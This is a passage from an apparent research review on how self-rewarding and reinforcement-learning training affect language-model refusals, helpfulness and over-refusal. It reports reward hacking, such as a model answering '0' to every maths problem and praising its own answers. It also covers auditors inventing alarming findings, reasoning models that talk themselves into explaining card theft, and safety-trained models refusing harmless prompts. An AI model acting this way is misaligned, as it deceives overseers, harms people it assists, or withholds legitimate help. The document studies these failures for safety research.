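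$$\Delta z_a = \eta \, \frac{N_a}{G} \big(\mathbf{1}\{a = L\} - f\big)$$

An answer's probability is proportional to e^z, where z is its score. N is the number of times the answer appeared among G samples, L is the most frequent answer, f is that answer's share of the samples, and η is the step size. The term in bold is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for the rest. So the score for 45 rises by η × 4/8 × (1 − 1/2), or 0.25η, while the scores for 63 and 84 fall by 0.19η and 0.06η. The table shows three updates with η set to 1, much larger than a real step, and assumes that each new set of samples matches the model's probabilities.

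| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (wrong) | 50% | 60% | 69% | 76% |
| 63 (correct) | 37.5% | 29% | 22% | 17% |
| 84 (wrong) | 12.5% | 11% | 9% | 8% |

Nothing in the loop counteracts the shift toward 45. As 45 becomes more common, it wins each vote more easily. Once all eight samples agree, f is 1 and the update is zero, because there is no disagreement left to learn from.

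Luck plays a large part in the outcome. If the first sample had contained one more 63 and one fewer 45, the same formula would have pushed the model towards the right answer. Hwang and colleagues prove that when two answers start close together, chance differences in the first few samples largely decide which one wins. In one of their simulations, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, one answer reached at least 95% of the probability on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them.

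This doesn't contradict the gains that Zuo and colleagues reported. A vote can improve a model's average score while reinforcing its wrong answers to particular questions, mostly hard ones, and more rounds of training won't correct those errors.

The model may also find answers that win votes without any reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that answers "0" to every maths problem agrees with itself perfectly and earns full reward. The paper proposes a reward that also depends on the reasoning, and is higher when the intermediate steps point to the answer early and consistently. Qwen2.5 3B scored 65.4% on a maths test with worked examples in the prompt, and 68.2% after training with this reward, slightly better than after training on the correct answers. So a self-generated reward can be harder to exploit than a simple vote, although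 these tests covered only reasoning.

The same arithmetic might apply to refusals, though nobody in these studies tried using a vote on them. A model that refuses a certain kind of request 70% of the time would probably move towards always refusing it, and one that refuses 30% of the time towards never refusing. The vote would make the model more consistent but no better at telling which requests are harmful.

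A model that scores its own answers lacks even the constraint of agreement. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked Qwen3.5 2B to give each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Most of the prompts were about the model itself, AI risk or moral dilemmas. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the request for a score and half used another. After up to 600 steps, the runs had produced very different personas, including a party loyalist, a lover of the universe and several that claimed to have feelings. In at least one run, the model included praise for its answer in the answer itself, calling it "a full Band 10/10".

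That last result is reward hacking with a self-generated reward. The others are harder to classify, because without criteria there was no intended behaviour to depart from. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret. But the spread of outcomes resembles the competition between answers in a majority vote. Chance features of early samples earned slightly higher marks, and training amplified them.

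None of these experiments shows that self-marking produces the kind of reward-seeking measured on o3, where a model acts on a belief about its grader against its users' wishes. Running the test with two sets of documents on a self-rewarding model, before and after several rounds, could settle whether it does. So far, the evidence that reward teaches new aims comes from training with outside graders. The evidence from self-generated reward is mostly about entrenched errors and odd habits.

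### Rewards that stay in the prompt

A model can also respond to past rewards without being trained on them, as with the customer-service agent that learned from its records to offer refunds. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that such experience can push an agent to a tipping point at which it abandons the behaviour its developers trained into it. In their experiments, they put a record of earlier decisions and rewards in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

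In the first experiment, an agent could solve maths problems directly, losing 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool on a hard problem therefore raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, but using it on an easy problem that the agent can solve anyway lowers the score by half a point. The researchers gave agents increasing amounts of experience with easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. Two versions of Qwen3 4B had been further trained to use the tool, one on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and one by reinforcement learning (GRPO).

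| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3 4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3 4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The effect of the extra training faded quickly, and both trained versions ended up slightly less accurate than the model without it. Accuracy varies from round to round, but the fall in tool use is large and fairly steady for the Qwen3 models. The agents learned a bad lesson from unrepresentative experience, and nothing suggests that they acquired a new goal, so calling this a loss of alignment overstates what happened.

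In the second, more relevant experiment, eight agents built on Qwen3 8B each chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, the untrained agents initially colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds in which every agent saw what the others had done and earned, collusion rose again if success required only two or four colluders. If it required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion.

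Both experiments show that the direction of drift depends on what the environment rewards. The researchers wrote the rules that set those rewards, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model grades itself. Deleting the record should undo the change, but it wouldn't undo a change in the weights.

### How far better graders would help

Many of these failures began with a reward that someone could improve. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and included harmless models in the training. The new reward was harder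 to hack, and the auditor matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and rarely accused a harmless model.

Developers can also limit what a model learns from the hacks that remain. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead direct the learning from detected hacks into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. This prevented even some hacks that the monitor hadn't detected, and the model still learned the task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

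This reply is strong against reward hacking and against errors that a loop keeps reinforcing. Checking a sample of majority-vote labels against known answers, for example, would show how often the vote was wrong. The reply is weaker against reward-seeking. A better grader gives a reward-seeker fewer chances to gain from cheating, which removes much of its advantage during training. But if a model has already become a reward-seeker, a perfect grader will score it the same as a model that wants to do what people intend, so training won't favor either one. Højmark and colleagues expect ordinary alignment training to have the same difficulty, because the model may learn only what the grader rewards in the new situations.

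## What weakens refusals when the training data contain nothing harmful

The Absolute Zero models lost refusals even though the Python interpreter graded their exercises correctly, so better graders would not have prevented the loss. Researchers disagree about what causes such losses and how often they happen.

This problem predates self-training. In 2024, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data could weaken its refusals even when the user meant no harm. The usual explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights that refusals depend on. Forgetting is probably part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why some harmless data weaken refusals far more than other harmless data do.

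### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation, which is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Shao and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the declines they measured.

Suppose a model opens 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and complies 80% of the time when it opens any other way. It therefore complies with about 0.8% of harmful requests. If maths training then teaches it to open 90% of all replies with "Okay, let me work this out", and nothing else changes, compliance rises to 72%.

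Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for this effect in three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They found a pattern linked to refusal in the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally at each token. Strengthening the pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut its attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and weakening it raised the rate to 75%. While the reasoning models read a harmful request, the pattern partly matched the one in ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. It dropped sharply at the first word of the reply, but only in the reasoning models.

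The researchers then forced the reply to start with the word "Safety". On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The longer opening "Let's think about safety first" was slightly less effective.

A further experiment suggests that the position of such an opening matters, and not only its reminder about safety. The researchers trained a special token to make replies safer. Placing it just before the reply cut the two models' rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained in the same way to go before the user's request raised the rates above those with no token.

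The first word doesn't determine whether the model refuses, though, since most replies began with "Okay" or "Alright", including some that ended in refusal. The comparison with ordinary models also isn't a true before-and-after test, because the Qwen reasoning model started from a maths model and not from the general one used for comparison. The special token made the Qwen model refuse more harmless requests too, raising its over-refusal score on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2%.

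### Models that talk themselves into complying

A reasoning model writes a long passage of thinking before it answers, which gives it many chances to change course. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models often use this passage to reason their way out of refusing. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model recognises the problem, but then supposes that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user never mentioned this, and explains how to steal the details.

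On StrongREJECT, nine reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters had attack success rates of 60% to 95%, while the ordinary models used for comparison had rates below 5%. The training data don't seem to have directly taught the reasoning models their excuses for complying. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 problems, mostly in science and maths, and researchers found none of the common excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in that data.

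The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same prompts as safe or unsafe, the models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Millidge's view predicts this result, since he expects the ability to judge harm to be robust. But every prompt was harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence, because in more than 85% of the replies with self-jailbreaking, the model had correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal.

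To find out what the excuses do, the researchers looked for two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the model from which s1.1 7B was trained. For the *compliance direction*, they gave it 100 safety-related questions with paired instructions, one telling it always to help and the other always to decline. They kept the replies that followed the instructions and compared the average activations:

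$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{comply}} - \bar{h}_{\text{refuse}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here h stands for the activations at one token in one layer, and the bars mark averages over the two sets of replies. Dividing by ‖V‖, the combined length of the directions from all layers, puts the layers on a common scale. A higher score means the model is closer to complying. The *perceived-harmfulness direction* uses instructions to label every request unsafe or every request safe. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still be close to complying.

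In 102 hand-checked replies, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse, the replacement barely changed either score. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse brought back refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses, when they occur, affect whether the model complies.

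The excuses can't be the whole explanation, because 40% to 80% of the successful attacks contained none. The compliance score of s1.1 7B was also already high at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. Training had apparently made the model more willing to comply in general, and the excuses may be partly a result of that willingness.

Long thinking doesn't have to weaken refusals. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sent plain harmful requests to Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without thinking. It refused all of them without thinking and 99.8% when allowed up to 4,096 tokens of thinking. For the larger GLM-4.6, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. So the weaker refusals in Yong and Bach's models probably came from how the models learned to reason, or from a lack of safety examples during that training.

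### Fifty examples

Yong and Bach made s1.1 7B safer by retraining it from the original Qwen model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 safety examples. Each safety example contains reasoning about how the request violates a usage policy, followed by a refusal. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety examples, and performance on maths and science didn't decline. The same method cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

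The repaired Qwen model also held up fairly well when testers wrote the first words of a harmful answer for it. These attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time, so the repair must have changed more than the model's usual opening. Disguised requests from WildJailbreak still succeeded 19.7% of the time. About 37% of the repaired model's safe replies contained a self-jailbreaking sentence followed by a refusal, so the repair seems to have worked by making the model less compliant rather than by removing such sentences.

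Yong and Bach's approach worked much better than Shao and colleagues' attempted repair with 1,000 pairs of answers. Yong and Bach mixed their examples into the reasoning training instead of adding them afterwards, and they started from a model that already refused harmful requests. Either difference could explain the better result.

The repair may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which they didn't measure. Their 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000. Yang and colleagues trained three reasoning models on the full set, and over-refusal rose in all of them. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 1.6% to 44.8%. Fifty examples would presumably have a smaller effect, but a test on harmless requests would be easy to run and should accompany any claim that the problem is solved.

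### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Most of the models in these experiments learned to reason by imitating text from another model. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, and there is a fairly good argument that this causes less forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated knowledge, reasoning and coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by weakening old skills.

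Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 80% A and 20% B. If it instead imitates a textbook that always uses B, it ends up using B 100% of the time. Both resulting models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original behaviour is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

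The paper proves a general version for right-or-wrong rewards. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, P\* is the set of behaviours that always earn the reward, and Π is the set of behaviours the model can represent. Of all the perfect solutions available, training ends at the one nearest the start. Real training rarely reaches a perfect solution, so this describes a tendency.

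The experiments support the explanation. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition model. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers instead of penalising them caused about as little forgetting as the standard kind, so the low forgetting seems to come from training the model on its own current answers. In the image-recognition model, supervised fine-tuning on examples chosen to keep the divergence small caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

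None of this involved refusals. But if refusals behave like other skills a model already has, that would explain why supervised fine-tuning did much more damage than RLVR in Cho and colleagues' comparison. It might also explain an odd result from Yang and colleagues. When they trained Qwen3 8B on SafeChain, a dataset meant to make reasoning models safer, the model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT rose from 5.8% to 38.3%. Imitating outside text may have moved the model away from refusals that were better than those in the dataset.

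Shao and colleagues' imitation experiment fits less well. A coding model trained to copy the correct solutions from a self-play run lost more safety than the model trained by self-play. In contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning model's outputs forgot no more than that model did. The coding model that imitated self-play may have trained for longer or in larger steps, and so moved further from the original model. Measuring its KL divergence from the original on the coding exercises would show whether it had.

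### Three results that seem to conflict

Three studies tested models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and their main results differed. Cho and colleagues found no increase in harm on average across six models. Shao and colleagues found that all four Absolute Zero models became less safe. Yong and Bach listed two of their nine models, Nvidia's Nemotron and a maths model called UniReason, as trained by reinforcement learning alone, and both had attack success rates of at least 60%. The columns below present the studies in that order.

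| | Six RLVR models | Four Absolute Zero models | Nemotron and UniReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in harmful replies | Between −20 and +4 points | Between +3 and +12 points on question benchmarks | From under 5% to at least 60% |
| Starting model | Three base, three instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5) | Base (Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder) | A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1; Qwen3 14B |
| KL penalty (β) | 0.0001 or 0.001 in the researchers' own runs | As in the Absolute Zero code | Not reported |
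| Length of training | Stopped early, number of steps not reported | 200 steps in the rerun | "Prolonged" for Nemotron, not reported for UniReason |
| Prompt template | No chat formatting; reply begins "Let's think step by step" | Standard chat formatting | Developers' recommended settings |
| Thinking length | Not fixed | Not fixed; reply limited to 4,096 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier and a 0–4 scorer | A different judge for each benchmark, including the HarmBench classifier | GPT-5, counting any score above 1 out of 5 |

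The first two studies hardly conflict apart from their averages, since their results for Qwen2.5 7B are similar. Only the third result needs explaining.

Some of the difference between the two studies' results comes from how they scored replies. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to score replies on a five-point scale and counted a 2 or higher as a successful attack, even though a 2 meant a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. Shao and colleagues also used a five-point scale on the HEx-PHI benchmark, with a different rubric, but counted only a 5 as unsafe. Suppose a model refuses 35 requests out of 100, gives 60 replies that score 2 or 3, and gives 5 that score 5. Yong and Bach's threshold would make the model 65% unsafe, while Shao and colleagues' would make it 5% unsafe.

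Two studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B on prompts from the same benchmark. Its attack success rate was at least 60% in Yong and Bach's test and 37.4% in the test by Yang and colleagues, who used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Such measurement choices can therefore move a result by more than 20 points, though the 500-token limit on thinking may explain part of the gap. That limit could lower the rate by leaving less room to justify a harmful answer, or raise it by leaving less room to reconsider.

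Differences in measurement can't fully explain why Cho and colleagues found no collapse in their RLVR models. Their method found severe damage in s1.1 32B, a supervised model, as did Yong and Bach's, so it would have revealed any collapse in the RLVR models too.

SORRY-Bench found that missing chat formatting can weaken refusals. The missing formatting probably weakened them before training too, which might have hidden a smaller decline, because a model that already refuses less often in the "before" test has less room to drop in the "after" test.

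The starting model seems to best explain the high rates in the third study. Nemotron's developers applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yong and Bach acknowledge this in a footnote, but they compared Nemotron with the ordinary Qwen model, which had not learned from DeepSeek-R1. The larger distilled models in their study had high attack success rates without any reinforcement learning of their own, so Nemotron may have lost its refusals before the reinforcement learning began.

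UniReason is harder to dismiss. Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", which could mean the base model or the instruction-tuned one. The base model would have had little refusal training to lose. But if its developers started from the instruction-tuned model, UniReason is the clearest case so far of reinforcement learning on maths destroying refusals, and it contradicts the view that checkable rewards do not affect safety.

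The main difference is more likely to be the length of training than the KL penalty. Safety fell gradually over 200 steps in the rerun of Absolute Zero, so stopping early could have spared the RLVR models some of the decline. Cho and colleagues used a KL penalty so small that it can hardly have mattered, and the models in *RL's Razor* kept their old skills without one.

### How to settle it

The cleanest test would train one model in several ways. Researchers could start from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which usually refuses harmful requests, and make four kinds of copy:

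- one that learns by reinforcement learning on problems written by people
- one that learns by reinforcement learning on problems it writes itself
- one that imitates its own correct answers
- one that imitates a stronger model's long reasoning

The first, third and fourth would use the same problems, which should be hard enough to leave the model plenty to learn, because the instruction-tuned models in the RLVR study barely improved at maths. The researchers would save each copy every ten steps and compare coples when they reached the same maths score. Otherwise a method could look safe because it had taught the model less. Repeating every run three times would show how much the results vary by chance.

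Researchers should test each saved copy on the same harmful and harmless requests, with and without chat formatting, and with thinking limits of zero, 500 and 4,096 tokens. At least two judges should score every reply on a full scale, so that readers can compare strict and lenient thresholds. The test needs about 1,000 harmful prompts. With that many, if a model complies with 10% of them, a change of less than about 2.6 percentage points between two tests could easily be chance. With StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, that margin rises to about 4.7 points, and many of the disputed changes fall between the two margins.

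Each possible cause would produce different results. If self-jailbreaking is the cause, refusals should return when the model answers without thinking. If the damage is in the opening words, forcing a cautious first word should restore most refusals in all four kinds of copy. A difference between the first two kinds would show that who writes the problems matters, an effect no study has yet isolated. If copies with the same KL divergence on the maths problems lost the same share of their refusals, regardless of how they were trained, forgetting would be the most likely cause. Developers could then watch for lost refusals during training without using harmful prompts.

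## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness rise and fall together

Most of the studies so far asked whether refusals survive training. Researchers also disagree about whether a model can become more helpful and more harmless at once, or has to give up some of one to gain the other. Helpfulness here includes both ability, which researchers usually measure as accuracy in maths or coding, and willingness to answer harmless requests, which over-refusal tests measure. The two don't always change together. A model can lose no accuracy in maths and still refuse a third of the harmless questions that sound suspicious.

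### The tension in 2022

Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness a few months before it published Constitutional AI, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers talked to language models and compared pairs of replies. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained preference models, which score replies, on different mixtures of the two datasets.

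A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. This happened because the two goals conflict on some requests. If someone wants to plan a bank robbery, for example, the fuller answer is the more harmful one. Preference models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data did well on both tasks.

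The conflict was weaker in larger models. The researchers varied the weight λ on harmlessness in the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. One suggested explanation is that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply what they learned about helpfulness to reasonable requests and what they learned about harmlessness to harmful ones.

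The tension reappeared when Bai and colleagues used these scores as rewards. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had trained it too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, because a reply like "I can't answer that" earns a good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. The model could also learn from their data what to avoid, but the data had no examples of a really good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this.

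The same training lowered small models' scores on tests of general ability, but it raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. So in the larger models, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted mainly over which requests to answer, rather than how well the model could answer them.

### Voting on maths, with and without other prompts

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured ability and safety together in a loop whose reward comes entirely from the model. They trained five instruction-tuned models with TTRL, which rewards answers for matching the model's own majority vote. The questions came from AMC, an American maths competition. Each question got 64 votes, and each run lasted 250 updates with no KL penalty. They measured safety with three collections of jailbreak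 prompts, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

They then repeated the training with other prompts mixed in with the maths questions. One version added jailbreak prompts, 60% as many as the maths questions. Another added 50 ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, an instruction-following dataset. These runs lasted 350 updates, so that the models still trained on the maths questions about as often as before.

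Each cell in the table gives accuracy on AMC, then the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k, one of the three collections. Both are percentages, and a lower attack success rate is safer.

| Model | Start | Maths only | Maths and jailbreak prompts | Maths and ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 / 27 | 14.8 / 24 | 10.7 / 5 | 14.4 / 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 / 22 | 37.7 / 21 | 35.0 / 10 | 33.7 / 25 |
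| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 / 9 | 10.8 / 7 | 6.1 / 2 | 6.2 / 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 / 5 | 31.5 / 4 | 18.1 / 1 | 16.9 / 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 / 1 | 14.0 / 1 | 9.0 / 1 | 9.5 / 3 |

With maths alone, every model got better at maths and its safety barely changed. On the other two collections, the attack success rate also stayed within six points of its starting value, except that Llama 3.2 3B's rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5%. This is good evidence that a model can improve using only a reward it generates itself without losing refusals. The Absolute Zero models lost safety in runs of similar length, but they practised code and started as base models. The evidence is limited because some of the rates were already close to 0% or above 90%, which left little room for them to move, and because the researchers didn't test plain harmful requests.

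Mixing jailbreak prompts into training usually made the models safer. Across five models and three collections of prompts, the attack success rate on prompts held back from training fell in 13 of 15 cases. It stayed at 1% in one case, and in the other it rose from 82% to 94%, when Qwen2.5 1.5B was tested on prompts originally designed to break Llama 3 8B.

The maths gains shrank in all of these runs, which Khattar and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". They measure it against the maths-only run, not the starting model, so a model can show a tax and still end up better at maths than it started. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 32.3% on AMC after training that included WildJailbreak prompts, about five points below its score after training on maths alone but eight points above its starting score. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 36% to 2%. Both Qwen models ended above their starting accuracy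 with all three collections, but the Llama models ended below theirs in eight runs out of nine, sometimes only slightly.

Some of the Llama models seem to have broken down. Llama 3.2 1B often replied to maths questions with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", and Llama 3 8B scored 0.0% on AMC after one run. A model that only repeats stock phrases won't give many harmful answers either, so this breakdown may explain part of the safety gain. The researchers didn't test whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

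The last column is the most worrying for developers because it contains nothing harmful. With 50 ordinary requests in the mix, all five models complied with more jailbreak prompts. The paper attributes this to the vote rewarding the models for following instructions, which made them more compliant in general. That may be right, but the training method compares each answer with other answers to the same request, so complying earns no advantage if all of them comply. The researchers didn't measure whether the models had got better at following instructions, which would have been an easy check.

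### Why refusals win votes

In theory, voting should push a model that refuses less than half the time towards never refusing. Khattar and colleagues summarise their results in much the same way, saying that the vote strengthens whatever the model already does most. Their figures only partly fit this. In three cases, the model complied with most of the jailbreak prompts at the start. Its compliance rate rose from 82% to 94% in one case, slipped from 90% to 88% in another, and fell from 74% to 0% in the third.

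A better explanation is that when a reply contains no maths answer, the voting program treats the reply's last token as its answer and counts votes for that. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers vary more in how they end.

Suppose 47 of 64 replies comply with a harmful request and 17 refuse. If 12 of the refusals end with the same word, and no more than five of the harmful replies share an ending, those 12 refusals win the vote and earn a reward, while the other 52 replies earn nothing. The model then becomes more likely to refuse, even though it complied in almost three quarters of its replies.

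So the vote favours the most uniform behaviour, which isn't always the most common one. Safety improved here partly because of how a maths-marking program handles text that isn't maths. In preliminary runs with a different rule, which gave every reply without a number the same blank label, the models became safer still, but not consistently. A third rule gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. When the researchers tried it on Qwen2.5 0.5B, jailbreak prompts in the mix no longer changed the model's safety or reduced its maths gains, though a deliberate attacker could get round the rule.

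Refusals are also more uniform than harmful answers when measured by entropy, which doesn't depend on the last word. Entropy is low when a model is nearly certain of its next token and high when many tokens are plausible. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured it across 1,000 jailbreak attempts in *Safety Instincts*. Llama 3.1 8B's entropy averaged 0.48 per token when it replied safely and 1.16 when it replied harmfully. Three other models had the same pattern.

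They then used low entropy as the reward:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here H is the entropy at token t and T is the length of the reply. The model gets the most reward for the reply it is most confident in, and the training uses no safety labels. After training on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, Llama 3.1 8B went from resisting 84.3% of jailbreak attempts to resisting 99.1%. Its MATH-500 score rose from 49.0% to 51.2% and its coding score from 59.1% to 61.0%. Llama 3.2 3B resisted every attempt and lost less than a point in maths.

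The reward worked without an outside judge only because earlier safety training had made these models confident when they refused. A model that was more confident when it complied with harmful requests would presumably become less safe under the same reward. Shen and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which may be why their models avoided the collapse seen in the Llama models trained by voting.

### What safety training costs

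*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite question of whether making a model safer makes it less capable. The researchers took models that had already learned to reason and trained them on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, while DirectRefusal examples contain one short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of maths and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

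| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1 32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised ability and lowered safety, and safety training did the reverse. Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at maths and science than it was before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues found much the same with two other reasoning models and conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other. In one case, training with SafeChain lowered the LIMO model's score on a science test by eight points without making it any safer.

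The results don't justify calling the loss of reasoning ability "unavoidable." The model trained five times on the DirectRefusal data, which consist entirely of harmful questions. The data gave it a thousand examples of cutting its thinking short and none of thinking a problem through, so it isn't surprising that it got worse at solving problems.

Later researchers trained one of the same models on the same data and found almost no loss of capability. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 76.0% in maths and coding before training on DirectRefusal and 75.7% after. Huang's team had found that the same model fell from 55.6% to 40.4% on the science test. The two groups used different tests and probably different training settings, so the size of the loss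 evidently depends on more than the model and the data.

However, the model that kept its maths performance also began refusing 15.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, having refused none before. In the study's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, DirectRefusal raised over-refusal from 2% to 72.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A developer who tested only maths and harmful requests would have thought that making the model safer barely reduced its helpfulness.

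Other studies have also found that safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after two kinds of safety training. The original model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It refused 41.2% after SafePATH training and 36.4% after STAR-1 training. When In and colleagues tested STAR-1 on the same model, over-refusal rose from 0% to 30%, while accuracy in maths and coding fell only from 72.6% to 71.2%.

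Over-refusal also appears early. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed models through safety training and found that, in the early and middle stages, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%. Two of the models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, the usual measure of success, but also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. This is probably because a model learns from each refusal example to refuse similar prompts, and "How do I kill a Python process?" looks similar to a question about killing someone.

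### Methods that report little or no cost

Several methods from 2026 make models much safer with no noticeable loss in reasoning, as SIGMA roughly did. They differ in how well they keep the models answering requests.

In and colleagues trained models to restate each request, write a sentence on whether it is harmful, and then either refuse or solve it. GPT-4o wrote the sentences about harm for the training examples. Training on 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average rate of harmful replies from 83.5% to 4.8% and slightly raised its average reasoning score. They then varied the number of harmless examples.

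| Harmless examples | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 84.8% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 52.0% | 61.9% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 25.2% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 14.0% | 59.8% |
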